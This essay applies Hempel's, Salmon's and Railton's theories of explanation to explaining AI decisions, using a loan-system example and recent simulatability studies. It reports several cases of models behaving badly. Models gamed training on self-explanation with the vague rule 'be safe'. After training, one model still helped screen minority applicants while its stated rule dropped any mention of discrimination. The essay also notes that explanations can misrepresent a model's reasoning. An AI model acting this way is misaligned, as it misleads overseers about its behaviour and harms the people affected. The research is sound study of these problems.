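The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could also apply to the second question. In Hempel's terms, they needed a law. If the second question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger.

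Hong and Roth repeated the experiment with two language models as judges in place of the volunteers. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict more without help. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern among their five predictors. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on its audience. Language models are also a questionable substitute for a human audience. On the questions the volunteers answered, the judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

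The results also depended on the form of the follow-up questions. Explanations improved the volunteers' accuracy by 6 points when Hong and Roth added background facts to the original question, but accuracy fell by 2 points when an older language model wrote the follow-up questions.

All these questions have yes-or-no answers, but nobody can be expected to predict a whole paragraph written by a system word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore checks, one piece of information at a time, whether the text falls within the range of outputs that the explanation led the reader to expect. This fits Hempel's view that we explain an event only under some description. A law about a language model might entail that its summary mentions the price, without entailing the exact words.

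### Predictors that do not need the explanation

A predictor can also do well without learning anything about the system. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. One classifier inferred people's professions from their biographies, and others identified the emotion in comments or classified film reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers had mislabeled half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would agree with them only 50% of the time.

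Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. This required reproducing at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, and explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier tended to lower their scores. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as deciding whether a comment expressed anger or annoyance.

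An obvious remedy is to hide the class names. If the predictor has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1", it can't simply solve the task, and has to learn what the classifier does from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem. They wrote a dummy explanation that only revealed the hidden name, for instance that Class_0 has to do with "surgeon", and it beat every genuine explanation method they tested.

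The loan system could have the same problem. Suppose we relabel its decisions A and B and ask people to predict them. Someone who learns only that B means "refused" can guess reasonably well from common sense about banks, and may do better than someone who learns something true about how the system treats debt. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy explanation in every test with hidden labels, using several predictors, and choosing more cases that the system gets wrong. Their own predictors were fairly small models that did not reason at length before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

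Normalized gain avoids part of this difficulty because it subtracts the accuracy the predictor achieves without the explanation. But an explanation may also help by supplying knowledge about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked language models questions about short passages and tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped a judge predict its answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 increased the judge's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points when predicting other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama and probably came from information about the passage.

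This may be why the two research groups disagree about step-by-step reasoning. In Hong and Roth's experiment, it helped the judge far more than short justifications written after the answer, which helped by only 3 to 4 points. Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations worked better than the reasoning for the Qwen models, whose reasoning was more than five times as long. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study already had all the facts about the patient or employee, so they needed to know which facts had mattered, and long reasoning can obscure that.

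### Changing the explanation or the behavior

If an explanation leads to poor predictions, one can correct the explanation or change the system to match it. Suppose the bank tells applicants that its system refuses exactly those with insufficient income. This is false, because the system also refuses people like Carla, whose income is sufficient. The bank can add debt and employment to the explanation in its letters, or it can keep the letters as they are and start approving people like Carla.

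Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained language models in both ways. They cite Hempel and Oppenheim's paper as part of the debate about what makes an explanation good, and adopt the view that a good explanation is one that helps others predict what the model will do. In their first experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named, biased coins. It could produce sequences with roughly each coin's proportion of heads, but often couldn't state that proportion. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own sequences. On coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the model had learned something general about describing its own behavior.

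In the second experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model to state its rule for when to refuse a type of request, such as those involving hate speech, and compared the rule with what the model did. At first, when another model used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused only 36% of them. After the researchers trained it to give more accurate rules, the figure was 92%. The normalized gain on a separate set of borderline requests rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

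Training the behavior to match the rules reduced the share of harmful requests that got past Llama in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. The rules also became a better guide to how Llama responded to the requests that the other model wrote for it to refuse, and it now refused 62% of them. But on the borderline requests, knowing the rules made the predictions worse, with a gain of −0.29.

A model can game this kind of training by giving a vague rule. In early attempts, Pres and colleagues found that models often converged on the rule "be safe" for every situation. A generous enough judge will find almost any response consistent with that rule, just as almost any refusal is consistent with "not the right fit". The researchers reduced the problem by asking for specific rules and by having a panel of AI judges with conflicting ethical outlooks decide whether each response followed the rule,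 since such judges tend to disagree when a rule is vague.

More accurate rules are not always better. One test request was to screen university applicants' statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the program's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After the training in explanation, the model still went along with the request, but its rule now excluded only things like bomb recipes and instructions for suicide. The judges gave the new rule and response full marks for consistency. The new rule is more accurate because it no longer includes a prohibition that the model doesn't follow. But a reader would have to notice that the rule doesn't mention discrimination to realize that the model might help with it.

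### Predicting the activity of single neurons

Researchers also use prediction to test explanations of a network's parts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarizes a method OpenAI published in 2023 for describing single neurons, the units that make up a network. GPT-4 received five text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, and the neuron's activity at each word or word fragment on a scale from 0 to 10. It wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only this description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

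The unit that reproduces the loan rule, for example, adds 2 to an applicant's total for sufficient income, subtracts 1 for high debt and adds 1 for long employment. If we describe it as "active when income is sufficient", we predict 1 for the four rows of the table with sufficient income and 0 for the other four. The actual totals are 3, 2, 2 and 1 for the first four rows and 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the others. The correlation between the predictions and the totals is about 0.82, although the description leaves out two of the three things that affect the unit.

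Many researchers now apply such scores to the output of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into many components, each active on only a few inputs. Researchers hope these components will be easier to describe than neurons, and the scores are meant to show which autoencoders succeed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores depend more on how researchers run the test than on which autoencoder they test. For one small language model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in correlation scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring components in one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

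In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a more basic problem with a popular variant of the test. In this variant, a language model reads a description and a snippet of text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen examined about 1,000 such tests from a public website, on components of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The software that generated the tests had put more marks on snippets where the right answer was "no" (3.6 on average) than on those where it was "yes" (1.9). A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number to expect on "no" snippets, was 97% accurate, while the language models that read the descriptions were 84% accurate.

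There was no sign that the language models were counting marks themselves, so they may have reached 84% without doing so. But a score isn't strong evidence for a description if a method that ignores the description scores higher. Chen therefore proposes that a score should count as evidence only if it beats every such method and drops when researchers swap the descriptions. This kind of test shows that some descriptions do carry information. On ordinary text without the telltale cues, activity predicted from the right description had an average correlation of 0.33 with actual activity, compared with 0.01 for a description of another component.

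A description may predict a neuron's activity perfectly without explaining what the neuron does. The neuron might be active whenever a text is about law and yet have no influence on the model's answer. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that predicted-activity scores take little compute but miss many failures, and distinguishes them from tests of whether a description captures a component's causal effect on the output. OpenAI had already checked its scores in 2023 against a more compute-intensive method of this kind, which replaces a neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measures how the model's behavior changes.

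### True or only useful

Researchers disagree about what a good simulatability score proves. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth state that they claim only that the explanations they tested helped people predict, not that the explanations were faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also separates an explanation's faithfulness from its usefulness and how convincing it sounds, and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

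The loan system shows that a false explanation can have a perfect score. If we test the income explanation on all of Ana's neighbors except Carla, whose case is the only one that would refute it, the predictor gets all six right and the gain is 1.

Real data can make such gaps hard to notice. Suppose nearly all applicants from the north, and hardly any others, have insufficient income. The false claim that the bank refuses all northerners and only northerners would then predict its decisions well, and a sample of real applicants might not include a single well-paid northerner. Researchers could invent one, but invented cases can be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method for altering cases to the breast cancer data, some of the resulting patients were medically impossible. Their own method avoids this by using real cases, but it doesn't separate features that usually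 occur together.

A failed prediction doesn't always show that an explanation is false, either. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which introduced this kind of test for language models, describes a model that explains an answer by saying that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would predict that the model will answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. But if the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The prediction needed an antecedent condition as well as a law, and the model was wrong about the condition. This can't explain the failure of the principle that GPT-5.2 gave in the driving dilemma, since the number of people was equal in both versions and the question stated it.

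So a high score supports an explanation just as successful predictions support any scientific hypothesis, and the support is stronger if someone has looked hard for exceptions. The loan system has only 16 possible inputs, so we could establish that a proposed rule is true of all its decisions by testing every input. Nobody can do this for a language model. Even if someone could, the tests would only confirm which inputs lead to which outputs. Many self-explanations also describe steps, such as first comparing the number of deaths and then applying a principle. As with surrogate models, these steps can be wrong even if every output matches.

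## Outcomes that the premises make only probable

Many useful generalizations about an AI system have exceptions. "The system refuses applicants with high debt" holds for most of them but not for Ben, so it can't serve as the law in a DN explanation. But medicine, genetics and physics rely on laws of this kind, and Hempel developed a second form of explanation that uses them, which he called inductive-statistical (IS).

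### From a statistical law to one patient

Hempel's standard example is John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin doesn't always work, so the explanation can only cite the high proportion of cases in which it does. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, wrote the general form like this:

```
p(G, F) = r        the probability that an F is a G is r
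i is F
==================  [r]
i is G
```

For Jones, F is a streptococcus infection treated with penicillin, G is quick recovery, and i is his illness. The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. The r in the first line is a fact about the world, roughly how often F's are G's in the long run, while the r in brackets measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

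Hempel held that a statement can be almost certain only relative to some evidence. He therefore rejected writing the conclusion as "Jones is almost certain to recover", which would make the argument look like an ordinary deduction.

Hempel required the probability r to be close to 1, since an explanation has to show that the event was to be expected. He set no exact minimum because any figure would be arbitrary. On this view, the law that a fair coin lands heads half the time can explain why 10,000 flips gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because that result has a probability above 95%, but not why a single flip came up heads.

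If the explanandum is itself a probability, deduction is enough. For example, the chance of heads is still 1/2 after a long run of heads, which follows from two statistical laws, that each flip has a 1/2 probability of heads and that the flips are independent. Hempel called this a deductive-statistical explanation.

### True premises for opposite outcomes

Suppose that the bacteria in Jones's throat belong to a rare strain that resists penicillin, and that hardly anyone with this strain recovers quickly, with or without the drug. We can then argue from true premises that Jones was very likely to recover quickly, because he took penicillin, and from other true premises that he was very unlikely to, because of the strain. DN explanations don't have this problem, because true premises can't entail both a statement and its denial.

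Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation and illustrated it with urns. One urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and 999 others hold only black balls. Someone picks an urn at random by drawing a numbered ticket, gets the first urn, and draws a white ball from it. The probability of drawing a white ball was 99% given that the first urn had been picked, but about 0.1% for the whole procedure, including the ticket draw.

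He also showed how to construct a rival to almost any IS explanation. For Jones's case, we define a class that contains his illness and all the treated infections that did not clear up quickly. Nearly every member of this class failed to clear up quickly, so membership makes it highly probable that Jones's illness would not clear up quickly. By 1968 he was excluding such contrived classes by requiring that the statistical premise be lawlike, but this requirement does not exclude the class of infections with the resistant strain, which is not contrived.

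Ben and Carla are in the same position as Jones. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the system refuses three quarters of those with high debt and approves three quarters of those with sufficient income. Both applicants have high debt and sufficient income. The bank could therefore cite Carla's debt to explain why it refused her and Ben's income to explain why it approved him. If the decisions had gone the other way, it could have cited Ben's debt and Carla's income. (Three quarters may be too low for Hempel, but the difficulty would be the same with higher figures.)

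High debt and sufficient income do not together determine the decision, since the system approves exactly half of the inputs that have both. Ben's long employment makes his approval certain, because the system approves every input with sufficient income and long employment, whatever the debt.

### The requirement of maximal specificity

Hempel's solution was to require the most specific information available. Suppose an explanation puts a case in class F and cites the probability of G among F's. If we know that the case also belongs to a narrower class within F, we must also know that G has the same probability there. In Hempel's malaria example, suppose 90% of people infected with the parasite develop the disease, but only 5% of infected people who inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent do. If Jones has both the infection and the gene and stays healthy, the gene explains why. If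 he becomes ill, we cannot explain his illness by the infection alone, because we know that he belongs to a narrower class in which the illness is rare.

Similarly, the requirement prevents a clerk from using the 3/4 figure for high debt if the clerk knows the loan rule and all four of Ben's answers. A clerk who knows only that Ben's debt is high, and that the system refuses three quarters of such inputs, may use the figure.

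Hempel considered the simpler remedy of allowing explanations only of events that we believe happened. We know that the bank approved Ben, so this condition would rule out explaining his refusal. Hempel accepted the condition but thought it didn't solve the main problem. If the bank had refused Ben, we could have explained the refusal just as readily from the same knowledge. An explanation that would have been available whatever happened doesn't show that the actual outcome was to be expected.

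The requirement needs an exception. We know that Ben belongs to the class of high-debt applicants whom the system approved, and the probability of approval in that class is trivially 1. Hempel therefore excluded probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) found this exception too narrow. If someone draws a red ball from an urn, the ball also belongs to the class of balls whose color is at the opposite end of the visible spectrum from violet. All such balls are red, but this follows from physics rather than from mathematics alone, so Hempel's exception doesn't cover the class. The class should be inadmissible because we can't tell that a draw belongs to it until we have seen the result.

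The requirement also has a drawback, which Hempel acknowledged. Whether an argument is an IS explanation now depends on what someone knows. A DN explanation can be true even if nobody has good evidence for its premises, but an IS explanation can't be true, only acceptable relative to a body of knowledge. If the first clerk shows Ben's file to the second, the 3/4 figure is still correct, but the argument that used it no longer qualifies as an IS explanation.

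This is especially a problem for systems like the bank's, because the rule and an applicant's answers fix the decision. Anyone who knows both must cite a probability of 0 or 1, so inductive-statistical explanations of the system's decisions are available only to people who lack some of this information.

### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

Salmon objected to the idea that an argument explains an event by making it probable. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, so if Jones takes it, his recovery is highly probable. But almost everyone who doesn't take it also recovers within a week. As Salmon understood the trials, the vitamin makes no difference, so it doesn't explain Jones's recovery. The requirement of maximal specificity doesn't exclude the argument from vitamin C to recovery, because it only rules out classes that are too broad, and the class of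 vitamin takers is too narrow.

What matters, on Salmon's view, is whether a fact makes a difference to the probability. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

```
P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A)
```

An explanation of why a member of A has B then consists of three pieces of information:

1. the probability of B in A as a whole
2. a division of A into cells, with the probability of B in each
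3. the cell to which this member belongs.

The cells must not overlap, must cover the whole population, and must each have a different probability of B. Each must also be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor divides it into parts with different probabilities of B. The list is not an argument, and no conclusion about what happened follows from it.

For the loan system, A is the set of 16 inputs and B is refusal, which has a probability of 5/8. High debt is relevant because it raises the probability of refusal to 3/4, but taking the postcode into account leaves it at 5/8, so the postcode is irrelevant. A factor can be irrelevant overall and still matter within some group, so we also have to check the postcode within each cell.

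The homogeneous partition has only two cells:

| Cell | Inputs | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| income insufficient, or debt high and employment short | 10 | 1 |
| income sufficient, and debt not high or employment long | 6 | 0 |

Dividing either cell by postcode doesn't change the probabilities. The partition is the loan rule in another form, so Salmon's method recovers the rule given enough data. But Ana and Carla are in the same cell, so they get the same explanation, although income was an obstacle only for Ana. The model requires merging cells with equal probabilities, which removes the distinction each applicant would care about most.

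Salmon could also say why a barometer's falling reading predicts a storm but does not explain it. Across all days, the reading is relevant to storms, but among days when the atmospheric pressure drops over a wide area, storms are equally common whether or not the barometer falls. The drop in pressure "screens off" the reading, which therefore has no place in the explanation. Salmon hoped to capture much of causation through such statistical relations, though they do not by themselves settle what causes what.

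### Explaining the improbable

Salmon's model does not require an explanation to make the outcome highly probable. On his model, untreated syphilis can therefore explain paresis, even though few people with syphilis develop it. A factor may even explain an outcome that it made less likely. Salmon imagined a game with two crooked pennies, used equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time, so the overall probability of heads is 50%. If the second penny comes up heads, learning which penny was used lowers the probability of that result from 50% to 10%. Salmon held that the use of that penny still explains the result, as an improbable outcome that occurs with a definite frequency.

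Knowing more about the toss, such as its speed, might make heads probable. Salmon therefore turned to radioactive decay, for which physicists have good reason to think that no such hidden factor exists. An alpha particle inside a uranium nucleus strikes the barrier around it about 10²¹ times a second, and each time it has a chance of roughly 1 in 10³⁸ of getting out. The only answer to why it escaped on a particular strike is that it had this tiny chance. If an explanation must show that an event was to be expected, this escape has no explanation. Salmon thought it a "peculiar prejudice" to hold that only highly probable events can be explained.

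It follows that if another particle strikes the barrier in the same circumstances and does not escape, the same facts explain that too. Salmon accepted this, though many people find it hard to. If the outcome is really a matter of chance, there is no further difference between the two particles to discover, and we understand the rare outcome as well as the common one.

Hempel could not accept that the same facts can explain either outcome, because such facts do not show that the actual outcome was to be expected. The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected for a different reason. Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* reports Mellor's view that to explain an event is to show that it had to happen, and that a high probability comes close to this by necessitating the event to some degree. On this view, an explanation that gives its event a probability of 1 in 10³⁸ is about as bad as an explanation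 can be. Salmon replied that degrees of necessitation depend on an arbitrary choice of starting probabilities.

Salmon's position is persuasive for uranium but weaker for the bank. A clerk who knows only about debt would have to explain Ben's approval by a fact that counted against it, since the probability of approval is 3/8 for all inputs but 1/4 for those with high debt. Hardly anyone would accept this explanation, apparently because we know there is more to find out. Salmon could say that the clerk's cell is not homogeneous, because income and employment divide it further. But with real data about people, nobody can be sure of having found every relevant factor.

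### Railton's deduction of a probability

Peter Railton offered a way to keep deduction without requiring high probability. According to Salmon, Railton saw that Hempel's "nomic expectability" combines two separate ideas, conformity to law and expectability. A radioactive decay may conform perfectly to a law and still be very unexpected. Railton dropped the requirement of expectability, so he could keep the lawful but improbable cases that Hempel had given up.

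In an account published in 1978, he explained a decay roughly as follows:

1. A theory of the nucleus entails that every nucleus of uranium-238 has a probability p of decaying within a minute.
2. This was a nucleus of uranium-238.
3. So it had a probability p of decaying within that minute.
4. It did decay.

The first three lines are a DN explanation of the probability. The fourth line doesn't follow from them. Railton added it in parentheses to report what happened.

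This avoids the ambiguity, because p belongs to the nucleus and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. But the law must be true of each case, so the process must really be a matter of chance. The account therefore doesn't cover the loan system. The figure of 3/4 for high debt describes a set of inputs, and for Carla's own input the probability of refusal was 1.

Critics can ask what the fourth line adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probabilities of decays, not the decays themselves. In that case an ordinary deductive account is enough, and it is unclear why we would need Hempel's IS model or Salmon's. Railton would presumably reply that someone who knows all four lines knows everything there is to know about why the nucleus decayed. That is a good reply, but it gives no reason why this nucleus decayed and its neighbor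 didn't, because on this theory there is none.

### Rules that hold for most inputs

Some explanations in explainable AI are also statistical. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had earlier devised LIME, introduced "anchors". An anchor is a rule about part of an input. When the rule is met, the classifier's output almost always stays the same, even if the rest of the input varies. For example, if a classifier rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be the presence of the words "not" and "bad". To test this, the method repeatedly replaces the other words at random and checks how often the output stays the same, typically requiring at least 95% of the time.

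Probabilistic abductive explanations specify how probable the premises must make the decision. We fix the values of some features, let the others vary, and compute the proportion of inputs that receive the same decision. The fixed features count as an explanation if this proportion reaches a chosen threshold and no smaller subset of them reaches it. With a threshold of 1, the result is a strict abductive explanation, which guarantees the decision. Strict explanations can list too many features for a person to take in, and a lower threshold can give a shorter one.

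Here is what two thresholds admit in the loan example, again with all inputs equally likely:

| Applicant | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, refused | insufficient income (1), or high debt (0.75), or short employment (0.75) | insufficient income (1), or high debt with short employment (1) |
| Ben, approved | sufficient income (0.75) | sufficient income with long employment (1) |
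| Carla, refused | high debt (0.75), or short employment (0.75) | high debt with short employment (1) |

At a threshold of 0.7, the ambiguity that Hempel identified occurs again. Ben and Carla both have high debt and sufficient income, but the method explains Carla's refusal by her high debt and Ben's approval by his sufficient income. If we lower the threshold to 0.6, every refusal has an explanation that cites no features, because the system refuses 62.5% of all inputs.

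At a threshold of 0.95, all the explanations are guarantees, but only because the example is so small. A single exception among 16 inputs would reduce the proportion to 15/16, or about 0.94. In a system with 20 yes/no features, a rule that fixes five of them covers 32,768 inputs, so the same threshold would allow more than 1,600 exceptions, and an applicant could be one of them.

Adding a true fact can also weaken these explanations. Sufficient income alone gives Ben a 75% chance of approval, but sufficient income with high debt gives him only 50%. This makes short explanations harder to find. Suppose a program starts with all of Ben's features and tries dropping them one at a time. If it tries dropping employment while high debt is still on the list, the chance of approval falls to 50%, so it keeps employment. If it never tries dropping employment again, it will miss the shorter explanation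 that cites income alone.

By Hempel's standard, no rule in the table with a probability below 1 explains a decision to someone with full access to the system, because that person knows the narrower class to which the applicant belongs. Such rules may still be useful summaries, but their percentages depend on which inputs we count. If half of the bank's real high-debt applicants had both sufficient income and long employment, the system would refuse only 50% of the group, and high debt would no longer pass the lower threshold as an explanation of Carla's refusal. A bank that sends out such explanations should therefore say which inputs it counted to get the percentage.

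### The accuracy of a trained network

Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that a network's weights provide a DN explanation of each output, also use Hempel's statistical model to explain how accurate a network is. Their example is again the network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images and tested it on 8,977 others, where it agreed with experts 77% of the time across the four categories and 87% of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. Erasmus and colleagues treat details of the training process as the statistical laws and the nature of the data as the particular facts. Together, these explain the network's accuracy if they make it probable that its outputs are accurate.

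Páez objects that Hempel's IS explanations concern individual events, such as Jones's recovery, and not success rates. The IS model also cannot be applied to individual outputs by way of the network's weights, because a trained network does not behave randomly. Saying that the network labeled a picture "cat" because it nearly always does so when shown a cat only repeats what the developers found when they tested it, and does not explain how it reached this output. Páez adds that Erasmus and colleagues do not say how details of training could become statistical laws.

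Páez is right about individual outputs, as the requirement of maximal specificity shows. Hempel assumed that a body of knowledge includes everything that follows from it. Anyone who has the weights and the image therefore counts as knowing the output, even if calculating it by hand would take years. That person has no use for a mere probability. A patient without access to the network could still have an IS explanation of her result, but it would be as thin as Páez says.

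His other objections are less damaging. It is reasonable to want a success rate explained, and Hempel would have classed such an explanation as deductive-statistical, so Erasmus and colleagues may only have chosen the wrong label. Training also usually involves chance, even if the trained network doesn't, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. One could train the same design many times on similar data and measure how accurate the resulting networks tend to be, which would yield a statistical generalization of the kind Páez finds missing. The generalization would have to specify the images carefully, since the mammogram network agreed with experts on 77% of images in testing but on 90% in the clinic.

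### Answers that a language model samples

A language model's answers, by contrast, usually depend partly on chance. Suppose the bank describes Carla's finances to a language model and asks for a one-word decision. The model gives "refused" a probability of 0.9 and "approved" a probability of 0.1. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "refused" if the number is below 0.9. On Tuesday it draws 0.41 and refuses Carla. On Wednesday someone submits the same description, the software draws 0.93, and it approves her.

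Hempel's inductive-statistical (IS) model explains Tuesday's answer but not Wednesday's, because Wednesday's was improbable. In Salmon's statistical-relevance model, the same facts explain both answers. On Railton's account, we deduce from the weights and the prompt that "refused" had a probability of 0.9, and then add which answer the software gave.

But software normally computes its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, so the draw is unlike the decay of a nucleus. If the bank has recorded the seed and runs everything in exactly the same way, it can deduce both answers, and each has an ordinary DN explanation. By Railton's standard, 0.9 is then not a real chance, though anybody who can't see the seed can treat it as one.

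So the single answer has an explanation, but most of what people want to know concerns the probability. The weights and the description of Carla explain why "refused" had a probability of 0.9 and not 0.2, and an engineer who wants to change how the bank lends has to work on that probability. The drawn number explains why Tuesday's answer differed from Wednesday's, which nothing about Carla's finances could explain. If the bank told her on Tuesday only that her debt was too high, it would hide that she might have got the loan by asking again.

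The probability also depends on a setting called temperature, which the bank can choose. A low temperature favors the most likely word, and a high one makes the chances of different words more equal. If the odds of refusal are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2. The same model with the same prompt therefore refuses Carla 90%, 98.8% or 75% of the time, depending on the temperature, so a complete explanation has to mention it.

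The exact wording of a longer answer is always improbable. If a letter of refusal has 100 words and the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, the exact letter had a probability of about 1 in 38,000. By Hempel's standard, nobody could explain why the model wrote that exact letter, even if it was very likely to write some letter of refusal.

Outsiders who can't read the probabilities have to estimate them by repeating the same request. If 18 of 20 identical requests end in refusal, the true probability of refusal could plausibly be from about 0.68 to 0.99. A single answer that contradicts an explanation is therefore weak evidence against it, unless the explanation implied that the answer could never occur.

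Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which again raises the question of which facts to include. Suppose that, given the prompt alone, a model has a 60% chance of refusing Carla's loan. It happens to begin its reasoning with her debt, and by the end the chance of refusal has risen to 99%. Maximal specificity requires us to use the second figure, so the reasoning makes the refusal highly probable and can explain it. But the model produced that reasoning partly by chance, and it might have approved the loan if it had begun with her income.

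## Irrelevant premises and how to remove them

Deciding which facts to include is a problem for strict deductions too, because adding irrelevant facts never makes a deduction invalid. In an example from Salmon, John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year and has not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes these pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones would avoid it. The deduction is valid, its premises are true and testable, and it needs the general premise about men who take the pills. It therefore meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but it doesn't explain why Jones isn't pregnant.

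An older example comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt, and the salt dissolves when it is put in water. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so this sample had to dissolve. But it would have dissolved without the spell.

The bank could explain Ana's refusal in the same way. Its system refuses every applicant from the north whose income is insufficient. Ana lives in the north and her income is insufficient, so the system refused her. If the bank put this in a letter, every sentence would be true, but Ana would probably conclude that her postcode had counted against her. She might even consider applying from her sister's address in the south.

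Denying that these general premises are laws requires a principled reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no generally accepted one. "All hexed salt dissolves" follows from "all salt dissolves", and it passes Goodman's test, since another sample would also have dissolved if someone had hexed it. Hempel's own example of a minimal covering law has a mild form of the same flaw. It specifies that ice melts in a glass of water, although the water level would also stay the same in a bucket.

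### Harmless in arguments, fatal in explanations

Salmon argued that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In deductive logic, a valid argument stays valid when premises are added, a principle called weakening. If insufficient income guarantees a refusal, so does insufficient income together with a northern postcode or a fondness for jazz. Adding such premises does no harm to a proof that the system refused Ana, but a reader who asks *why* it refused her will take each premise as something that mattered.

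Salmon concluded that explanations are not arguments, and in his own model only facts that change the probability of the outcome are relevant. A less drastic conclusion is that an explanation is an argument that meets a further condition of relevance.

Requiring every premise to be necessary for the deduction is not enough to exclude irrelevant ones. In the letter about northern applicants, the deduction fails without the premise that Ana lives in the north, because the law covers only northerners. The irrelevant detail is in both the law and the facts, and we can remove it only if we know the wider law that the system refuses everyone with insufficient income.

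### A law about light and the refusal of a loan

Irrelevance caused worse trouble for the 1948 paper's formal definition of explanation, and Hempel and Oppenheim noticed some of it. Their definition required that the explanandum E follow from the general premises T and the particular facts C together, but not from C alone. Suppose T is "all metals are good conductors of heat", E is "Mount Everest is snowcapped", and C is "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal, then Mount Everest is snowcapped." In formal logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its second half is true, so C is true. T implies the first half of C, so T and C together imply E.

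They blocked this trick before publication. Given T, we can establish C only by looking at Everest, so the argument uses E to explain E. They therefore required that some set of simple facts, compatible with T, entail C without entailing E. A simple fact here attributes a property or relation to particular things, or denies it of them.

Thirteen years later, Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved that the definition still let in almost anything. One of their constructions, which Salmon works through with different examples, can produce an explanation of Ana's refusal from the law that nothing travels faster than light. It starts by deriving a weaker general statement from that law:

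- **T\*:** Take any two things. Either the first is no faster than light, or, if the second applied for a loan, the system refused it.
- **C:** If either the moon is no faster than light or Ana did not apply, then the system refused Ana.
- **E:** The system refused Ana.

T\* is true because its first half is always true. C is true because the system did refuse Ana. The deduction then goes as follows:

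1. Apply T\* to the moon and Ana. Either the moon is no faster than light, or, if Ana applied, the system refused her.
2. Suppose the moon is no faster than light. Then, by C, the system refused Ana.
3. Suppose instead that if Ana applied, the system refused her. If she did apply, it refused her. If she did not, it refused her by C.
4. So the system refused Ana in every case.

C alone does not entail the refusal, and it also passes the test that Hempel and Oppenheim added. If we found that the moon was faster than light and that Ana had applied, we would know that C was true without looking up the decision, because its "if" part would be false. We will never find this, but the definition required only that it be logically compatible with T\*, which it is. It is not compatible with the original law about light, which is why the construction weakens that law. Salmon's example is that the law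 of diminishing marginal utility of money could yield a theory that "explains" the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, identified the mistake in Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, which required only that some possible facts would verify C, when it should have required actual ones. He showed that, as a result, the definition could turn any explanation with false antecedent conditions into a correct one. Suppose the bank says it refused Carla because her income is insufficient, but her income is sufficient. We can replace the false premise with "Carla's income is insufficient or the system refused her", which is true because the system did refuse her. Together with the law that the system refuses everyone with insufficient income, this new premise still entails the refusal, and the 1948 definition accepts the explanation.

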